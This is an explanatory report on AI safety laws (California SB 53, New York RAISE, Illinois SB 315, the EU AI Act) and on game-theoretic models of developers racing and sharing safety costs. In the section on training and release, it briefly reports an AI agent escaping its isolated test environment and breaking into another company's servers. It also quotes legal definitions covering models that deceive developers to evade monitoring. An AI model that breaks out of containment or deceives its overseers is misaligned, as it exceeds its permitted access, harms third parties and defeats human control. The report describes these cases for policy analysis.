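# How AI developers respond to safety regulation: incentives, costs and release pressures

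## What the rules require and how a developer can respond

AI safety regulation is a set of binding rules that require companies to assess, reduce or disclose the dangers of the AI models they build. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models can write, program, answer questions and operate software, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job. Frontier developers compete for customers, investors and staff. They also face what is usually called release pressure, the push to release new models sooner because of rivals' launches, investors' expectations and internal targets.

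Until 2025, developers mostly made voluntary commitments on safety, which were public promises that no law enforced. The main one was the safety framework, a published policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) made this practice a legal duty. The reason given in its findings is that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

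### From training to release

To build a frontier model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process a very large body of text, images and code over weeks or months. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer then trains the model further, rewarding good answers and teaching it to refuse some requests. Staff test how useful the model is and whether it has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If they find a danger, the developer can retrain the model, add filters, restrict who gets access, or keep the model in-house.

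The stages overlap. Staff often start using a new model for their own programming and research while colleagues are still testing it, and the model can already be dangerous at that point. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by operating software itself, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI had not released one of the two models it was testing at the time, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late.

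SB 53 attaches duties at several points along the way:

- Before release, a large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
- During internal use, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.
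- By the day of release, it must publish a transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card. Lending a model to outside evaluators does not count as release.
- After a "critical safety incident", at whatever stage, it has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger.

Most of this extra work need not delay a launch. Lawyers can draft a framework while the model is still training. A required task delays a launch only if it must wait for the finished model and then takes longer than all the other launch preparations. If those preparations take four weeks, for example, three weeks of danger tests add no delay, while six weeks of tests delay the launch by two weeks. SB 53 itself sets no minimum testing time or waiting period. The developer may publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, and needs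 no official's approval for either. Long delays are more likely to come from a bad test result, because the developer must then decide whether to fix the model and test it again.

### What binds whom in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have enacted duties of this kind. California's have applied since 1 January 2026 (*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, National Law Review, 2026). The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's wording (New York State Senate, bill S. 8828). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and a National Law Review summary (2026) lists the start date of each duty. The EU AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models.

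| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework; transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Framework; transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 72 hours; a filed statement of ownership and contacts | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
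| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection; yearly independent audit; a filed statement of ownership and contacts | Filed statement and ban on false statements: 1 January 2027. Framework, reports and audits: 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

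An operation is one arithmetic step in training, and the revenue figure includes a developer's affiliates. In California and New York, developers with revenue below $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. But the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties does not face them.

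Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment sharply cut New York's penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The amended law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the duties in New York could grow without a new statute. In Illinois, a missing or false filing also carries a charge of $1,000 a day, according to a second summary in the National Law Review (2026).

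The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that do not sign it must show this some other way. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to write a framework, decide what level of risk they will accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model.

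No federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to override them so far. The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which would originally have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her party takes over the House in January. A developer preparing for the 2028 Illinois audit can't know whether it will still be required by then.

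### Disclosure and safety itself

The state laws mostly require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part, but it does not have to show that the risk is low.

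California and New York define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

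The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone would probably qualify only under the deception clause, if at all. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things the state still has to secure.

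The state laws come closest to regulating safety itself when they require a large developer to "comply with" its own framework. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above some level of danger without certain safeguards, and it does so anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company chooses that level. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address and prescribes no test, threshold or safeguard for any of them, so it sets no minimum level of safety that every developer must reach. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Under these rules, a company that makes precise promises gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that makes vague promises.

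New York's wording is a little tighter than California's, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject rather than how it "approaches" the subject. Illinois also requires outside auditors to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work.

The EU AI Act regulates conduct more directly. A developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model and reduce the risks it finds, even if the developer's own policy doesn't commit it to doing so. The European Commission can demand further measures, or restrict or recall the model. But the Act doesn't specify how much developers must reduce risks, and the Code lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

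There is a case for starting with disclosure. Singer and colleagues warn that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed, and they present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design the safeguards and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. How much this achieves depends on whether anyone checks those claims.

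### The possible responses

A developer facing a new rule has six broad options.

- Comply in substance: tests show that a model can help make a pathogen, and the developer adds safeguards and tests again before release, as its framework requires.
- Comply on paper: the developer publishes a framework with thresholds so vague that no test result could cross them, and its teams work as before. Researchers call this decoupling, or symbolic compliance.
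- Delay or withhold a product: a trade-group head warned in December 2026 that some services may leave states where compliance is too difficult, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports.
- Break the rule: California accuses OpenAI of breaking state law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, an accusation that no court has yet upheld.
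- Lobby against it: the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto an AI law in May 2026, and he signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
- Ask for stricter rules: OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports.

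A company can respond in several of these ways at once. OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August and was sued in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and says it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

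SB 53's million-dollar cap does not limit the total a developer could lose, because the law's duties add to those in other laws and leave claims under those laws open. CBS News lists public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as the grounds for California's suit against OpenAI. Both are general laws that long predate SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The Associated Press adds that the state also wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take any profits from the risky ones.

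### Payoff and perceived payoff

The payoff of a choice is what the company gains or loses from it through revenue, penalties, reputation, and harm. The perceived payoff is what the decision-makers expect it to be. The two can differ greatly, and only the perceived payoff can influence the decision.

Deterrence is obedience that comes from the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. If a violation would cost exactly $1 million, managers who put the chance of being caught at one in ten expect to lose $100,000, while managers who put it at one in two expect to lose $500,000, under the same law and with the same facts. The full $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. The chance of being caught is also hard to estimate because SB 53 sets up no routine inspections, so the state depends on developers'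 reports, what outsiders notice in published documents, and employees. The law's special protection for whistleblowers covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

Misjudging the benefit of an early release matters just as much. A company that overestimates what it would lose by launching a month after a rival may cut its tests short for a benefit it won't get.

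### What each kind of evidence can show

People outside AI companies cannot watch release decisions being made, so the evidence about them is indirect. Formal models show how companies would act if they had certain goals and information, but not whether real companies have them. Experiments can isolate the effect of one factor, such as a larger penalty, but the participants are seldom AI executives with billions at stake. Surveys record what people say they expect, which is closer to perceived payoff than most evidence is.

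Company accounts and cost estimates quantify the actual payoff, though the company often supplies the figures and may have an interest in making them large or small. An audit of published promises can establish that a document exists and covers what it should, but rarely that it changes how engineers behave. Cases where a regulator acted, and comparisons of release dates with rivals' launches, show how companies behave when money is at stake. That behaviour usually has several causes, however, and the company's stated reason may not be the true one. Older industries such as medicines and aviation have decades of records on inspections, fines and accidents, which AI lacks. Their products change far more slowly, and their regulators can usually stop a sale.

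## Models of developers racing each other

A developer that cares about safety can still have good reason to cut safety work when rivals are close behind. Economists and AI researchers study this problem with race models, formal models in which rivals choose between speed and safety and the first to finish gains most. Suppose two developers each plan six weeks of safety testing. Either could launch first by dropping three of those weeks, and it would get the whole benefit of launching first while its rival and the public bore part of the added risk. The other developer can reason the same way, so both drop three weeks. Neither gains on the other, and both AI models are less safe than either company wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem.

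Economists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Race models differ mainly in how dangerous the equilibrium is and what would make it safer.

### One race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. The e stands for "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for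 it as a disaster.

Now suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level slightly has a better chance of winning, though the improvement is small if µ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The price is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, that is one case in n, so each team has less reason to be careful as the field grows. Gain and price balance when

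safety level = µ / (e × n)

and teams take every precaution if the formula gives 1 or more. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are perfectly safe. Three teams choose a safety level of 0.67, and five choose 0.4, which puts the chance of disaster at 60%. If the five teams minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance would be 20%.

Surprisingly, teams can become less safe when they know more about each other's capabilities or their own. If the two teams that were perfectly safe while they knew nothing each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%. If each also learns the other's, it rises to 42%. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak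 teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

One limitation of this model is that each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers set a new testing budget for each model, can restore safety work after a scare, and can respond when a rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race at full speed. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

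Information also has a different effect when firms can react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal models for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues studied knowledge of how capable rivals are, in a game where no one can respond to a rival's actions, so their result is a weak argument against transparency about what developers are doing.

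### When safe work becomes the norm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers as imitating each other rather than calculating their best strategy. In its computer model, 100 developers race in pairs over many rounds, and those that do badly tend to copy the strategies of those that do well. Some always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Safe work costs a little and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed, s, but an unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. Developers earn some income in every round and a large prize for finishing.

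When the prize dwarfs the income, two thresholds decide what happens. Both follow from average payoffs per round, counted here in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds that safe work needs:

- Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers share it too, but they finish s times sooner and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each gets 0.5 × s × (1 − p). Safety is collectively better when s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p exceeds 1 − 1/s.
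- Whether safety spreads depends on how well it does against a mixture of rivals. A safe developer gets 0.5 against a safe rival and practically nothing against an unsafe one, which always finishes first. An unsafe developer gets s × (1 − p) against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Adding up each side, safe work comes out ahead only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. At p = 0.6, between the two, a developer's payoffs are:

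| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff from working unsafely, whatever its rival does. Both therefore work unsafely and get 0.3, when they could have had 0.5 by both working safely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that makes both work safely raises their payoffs, even though it restricts them.

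At disaster risks below 0.33, the same rule would lower developers' average payoff, because the speed they gain by working unsafely is worth more than the losses from disasters. This measure counts only the developers' own payoffs, so a regulator who also counted harm to the public would find safety worthwhile at a lower risk than 0.33.

Above 0.78, a rule has nothing to change, because unsafe developers lose so often that the others stop copying them.

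Incentives also vary within the middle zone. At p = 0.7, a developer facing a safe rival gets 0.45 from unsafe work and 0.5 from staying safe. It would therefore be careful if it trusted its rival to be careful, and only fear of an unsafe rival would push it towards unsafe work. In that part of the zone, credible reassurance that the rival is working safely could partly replace a penalty.

The thresholds depend on the speed advantage from skipping safety work. Much of that work can run alongside other launch preparations, in which case skipping it saves little time. At s = 1.1, safety is collectively better once p exceeds 0.09, but it doesn't become the norm without a rule until p exceeds 0.70. A rule therefore helps over a wider range of p when safety work adds little time.

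The range also widens with more developers. For s = 1.5, the lower threshold stays at 0.33, while the upper one rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. The upper threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Copying a rival's last move often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, but it doesn't help here because the copier is already behind by the time it responds.

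In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers sanction unsafe rivals by slowing them down, or reward safe ones by speeding them up. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Sanctions usually reduced unsafe work in the middle zone more than rewards did. But when sanctions were very effective, they also suppressed risk-taking below the lower threshold, where it is beneficial in the model. Rewards did not have this effect. The researchers therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

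### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Resources put into safety lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, but delay its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

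In this model, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, even the winner should expect a loss, yet the firms keep racing. In an invented example, AGI is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 6% with three firms and 15% with six. With three firms, the winner can expect 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4. With six, it can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, but a losing firm can expect −15 because it faces the same risk of catastrophe without the prize. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

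*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the racers' decisions. This is true only if a firm's decision leaves the risk unchanged. In the example, a sixth firm with a one-in-six chance of winning has an expected payoff of about −13.6 if it enters. It should enter if doing so raises the chance of catastrophe from 14% to 15%, because staying out gives −14. It should stay out if entering raises the chance from 13% to 15%, because staying out then gives −13. Racing at an expected loss therefore makes sense for a firm that adds little to the danger. The argument is weaker for a market leader whose speed sets the pace for everyone else.

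The effect of extra money or computing power on the risk of catastrophe also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can still make catastrophe less likely, because each firm can put resources into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make catastrophe more likely. Limits on chips or computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms and lower it when there are many. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

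### The number of developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the effect of extra competitors with numbers. In its model, each laboratory decides what share of its chips to use for making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which three competing companies complete this race in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions about a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

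| Racing laboratories | Fall in hazard each requires before it accepts a month's delay | Share of computing power used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Hazard here is the risk that builds up over the race. The table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds a fixed danger of its own, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

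Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before he co-wrote the AGI paper. In that model, the worst case is two rivals, at least when firms value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. Adding more rivals makes every firm more careful, because a slightly more powerful product may well decide the winner between two firms but rarely does among ten, while a catastrophe remains about as bad for each firm.

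The two results differ because an additional firm affects risk differently in each model. In Polborn's model, the risk depends only on the least restrained firm, so a careful newcomer adds no danger. In the later model, newcomers take part of a fixed pool of resources, and more of the pool goes to speed. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging teams to merge. Whether mergers would make AI safer depends on which of the two models fits the industry, and none of these papers tests that against data. The safest conclusion is that going from one developer to two or more creates the problem, since this happens in most of the models. The effect of going from three to six is still in dispute.

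### Common rules and one company's restraint

In Polborn's model, all firms end up with the same level of restraint, and the preferences of the most reckless firm alone determine how high that level can be. No restraint is always a possible outcome, because a more careful firm that held back on its own would reduce its chance of winning without reducing the risk. This is the strongest version of the collective-action argument for common rules. In the model, a promise from the most careful developers changes nothing, and a rule works only if it binds the developer least willing to accept it.

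By Gan's figures, a common rule would lower the cut in hazard that justifies another month of delay from 8.3% to 0.25%. Of the 8.3% that a racing laboratory requires, 0.25 percentage points reflect ordinary impatience, since later income is worth less. Another 0.5 points arise because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize to a rival. A rule that sets the same pace for all three leaves only the impatience, because no laboratory can overtake another and the industry counts the whole hazard. The race then takes 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. That is slower than any government is likely to demand, but even a common rule that delayed the finish by at most 12 months would lower the chance from 75% to 47%.

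However, the size of the 7.5 points comes from an assumption. Gan chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The figure shows what could explain such a race, but it is not a measurement of real companies.

If one company slows down alone, in Gan's calculations its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, and find that rivals should slow down too if the company's commitment is credible. That requires a commitment device, an arrangement that leaves the company worse off if it breaks its promise. California's requirement that companies comply with their own safety frameworks works a little like a commitment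 device, but a company can rewrite its framework, so rivals have little reason to rely on it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the paper's model, firms can permanently stop developing, and once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if its rival does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on a quick response to its own restraint. The same can happen if they have little trust in each other's good sense.

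Better monitoring can make things worse, though. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only once detection is fast enough.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but leaves each free to choose its speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race, because a laboratory still gains just as much from getting ahead. The state disclosure laws don't limit speed either. They might help companies monitor one another, but California's summaries of internal-use risk go to a state office, so rivals would not learn from them that a company had paused. A minimum safety standard would bind all companies more directly, although it can have side effects. The same reasoning explains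 how a company can race while sincerely asking for common rules, though companies also have other reasons to ask for them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first developer to succeed ends the race and takes the whole prize. In practice, frontier developers sell one model after another, and a company that launches second still finds customers. Gan allows for this with a model in which finishing early makes winning more likely but not certain. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% when all three are level. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if a lead counts for half as much, and rises to 81% if it counts for twice as much. Polborn also lets every firm have a product, and finds that firms still abandon all restraint if a small technical advantage is decisive enough. The danger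 therefore comes more from how much a small lead is worth than from having a single winner.

Han and colleagues find a sharper change when the finish is very distant and regular income outweighs the prize. Safe developers then do well without help, and unsafe ones succeed only if both disaster and detection are unlikely. In the middle zone that remains, developers are more cautious than is good for their own average payoff, so stricter monitoring makes them worse off. A regulator who mistook one situation for the other would push developers in the wrong direction. The present AI market looks like a mixture of the two, with growing income now and a decisive prize that at least some managers expect later.

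A second weakness is that the players in these models know their payoffs, whereas nobody has measured p or s for a frontier model. A manager who puts p at 0.2 will see a safety rule as only a burden, and one who puts it at 0.6 will see it as a way out of a trap, even if they run identical companies. Gan's conclusions also depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe. The share of the extra risk from racing that the contest for the prize explains varies with which force is removed first, but it averages 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed pace of the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual payoffs, arguing that racers may overestimate what they would win and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing may not be in an actor's own interest. If that is right,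 some developers are in a worse position than the prisoner's dilemma implies, because they are giving up safety for an advantage they misjudge. They may also misjudge their rivals, which is easier to test in experiments.

Finally, all these models treat a developer as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. The model by Han and colleagues makes the weakest assumptions, since its developers only copy what works, but each company still switches strategy as a whole. In a real company, the safety team may want six weeks of tests while the product team has promised customers a date, and the outcome can depend on who has the authority to stop a launch. A legal duty could strengthen the safety team's position even if the expected fine were too small to matter to the company as a whole. Race models cannot represent this effect because they leave out the separate teams within a company.

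## Models of how a rule changes safety spending

Frontier developers also supply other businesses, which adapt a general-purpose model for a particular use. For example, a company that makes software to summarise doctors' notes may start with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and adjust it for clinics. The developer can spend money on safer training and general tests, and the software company can spend money on clinical checks and human review. A rule that binds one of them can change how much the other spends on safety, even if neither has a rival.

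*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a game in which a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for an AI developer, its business customer, or both. In this model, setting a low minimum for the customer alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

### How a weak floor backfires

The two players are a maker, which builds the general-purpose AI, and a specialist, which adapts it for one market. The maker moves first and brings the technology to a safety level m. The specialist then raises it to a final level S or walks away, in which case both get nothing. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the maker receives a share δ of that revenue. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that either company can improve, and the payoffs are:

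maker's payoff = δ × r × S − c₀ × m²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × r × S − c₁ × (S − m)²

The coefficients c₀ and c₁ set how costly safety work is for each company. Because of the squares, each further unit of safety costs more than the one before.

Suppose that customers pay 1 for each unit of safety, each company always gets half of the revenue, and both cost coefficients are 1. (The results for this example are this author's calculations from the formulas, not figures from the paper.) Without a rule, the specialist earns 0.5 from each extra unit of safety and stops after adding 0.25, because further work would cost more than it earns. The maker faces the same costs and revenue, so it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company gets 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

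Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.45 for the specialist alone. Final safety falls to 0.45, from the 0.50 the product reached without the rule, because the maker can now contribute nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist complies because it still gets 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.45² = 0.0225, and it would get nothing if it withdrew. The maker gets 0.225 without spending anything.

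Before the rule, the maker would have lost money by supplying nothing, because the specialist would still have added only its usual 0.25, leaving the maker with 0.125. Under the floor, the specialist must fill the gap, so the maker avoids that loss.

In this example, specialist-only floors between 0.375 and 0.50 all backfire. A floor below 0.375 doesn't, because the maker earns more by doing its share than by only just meeting the floor. A floor at 0.50 or above can't backfire, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as before. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a weak floor as one at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway. By that definition, a regulator who only writes current good practice into law has set a weak floor.

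Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue in this game, some weak floor backfires. A floor can do more damage when the maker has the stronger bargaining position and so gets more of the revenue. If the maker gets only 20% in the example, floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire, and safety falls by at most a tenth. If it gets 80%, the range starts at about 0.30, and safety can fall by almost 40%.

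Some weak floors still backfire when the companies can renegotiate the split. The researchers simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits and found such cases under each of three standard ways of striking a bargain.

### Floors on both companies

The regulator could instead require 0.30 from the maker and 0.60 from the finished product. Each company then contributes 0.30, which makes the product safer and raises each company's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.30² = 0.21. The table compares this rule with the alternatives under the same assumptions.

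| Rule | Maker supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.45 on the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Floor of 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.30 on the maker | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Floors of 0.30 on the maker and 0.60 on the specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

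A floor of 0.60 on the specialist alone makes the product just as safe as the two floors together. However, the maker then supplies only enough to keep the specialist from abandoning the deal, and takes all the profit. This gives the specialist good reason to oppose the rule and the maker good reason to support it.

The companies could try to get the benefit of the two floors by promising each other 0.30. But once the maker has delivered, the specialist does slightly better by adding 0.25 than by keeping its word (0.2125 against 0.21). The maker can foresee that this would leave it with 0.185, less than it would get with no deal, so it supplies only 0.25. The two floors act as a commitment device, since each company can do more knowing that the other must too.

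The companies would accept quite demanding floors. Their joint profit is highest with floors of 0.50 for the maker and 1.00 for the specialist. These floors double the product's safety and give each company a profit of 0.25. If the companies contribute equally, both are better off with a rule than without one as long as final safety is below 1.50. Above 2.00, they would rather not make the product.

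A company can therefore want regulation to bind its suppliers or customers rather than its competitors. A private contract might achieve some of this without a regulator, for example if a maker wrote enforceable safety duties into its licence. Laufer and colleagues let the companies in their game agree only on how to split revenue, but they acknowledge that other contracts are possible.

### When the result weakens

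Backfiring matters less when customers pay little for safety. If they pay only 0.1 per unit in the example, the companies reach a safety level of 0.05 without a rule, and only floors between 0.0375 and 0.05 backfire. Any floor above 0.05 makes the product safer.

Laufer and colleagues also study a version of the game in which the companies choose how well the product performs. They prove that if both companies have reason to invest in performance and safety without a rule, some weak floor will lower safety. If safety work makes performance much more expensive, the companies may invest only in performance. No floor can lower safety in that case, because it is already zero without a rule.

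This limits what the result implies about catastrophic risk. A clinic will pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes about its patients, but it gains little when the underlying AI refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. When the benefits of safety go to outsiders, companies probably provide little of it voluntarily, so even a modest minimum requirement is likely to help.

Free-riding also requires the maker and the specialist to be separate companies. A developer that sells its own chatbot is both, so it keeps all the revenue from its safety work. In the example, it would choose a safety level of 1.00 without any rule, twice the level the separate companies reach.

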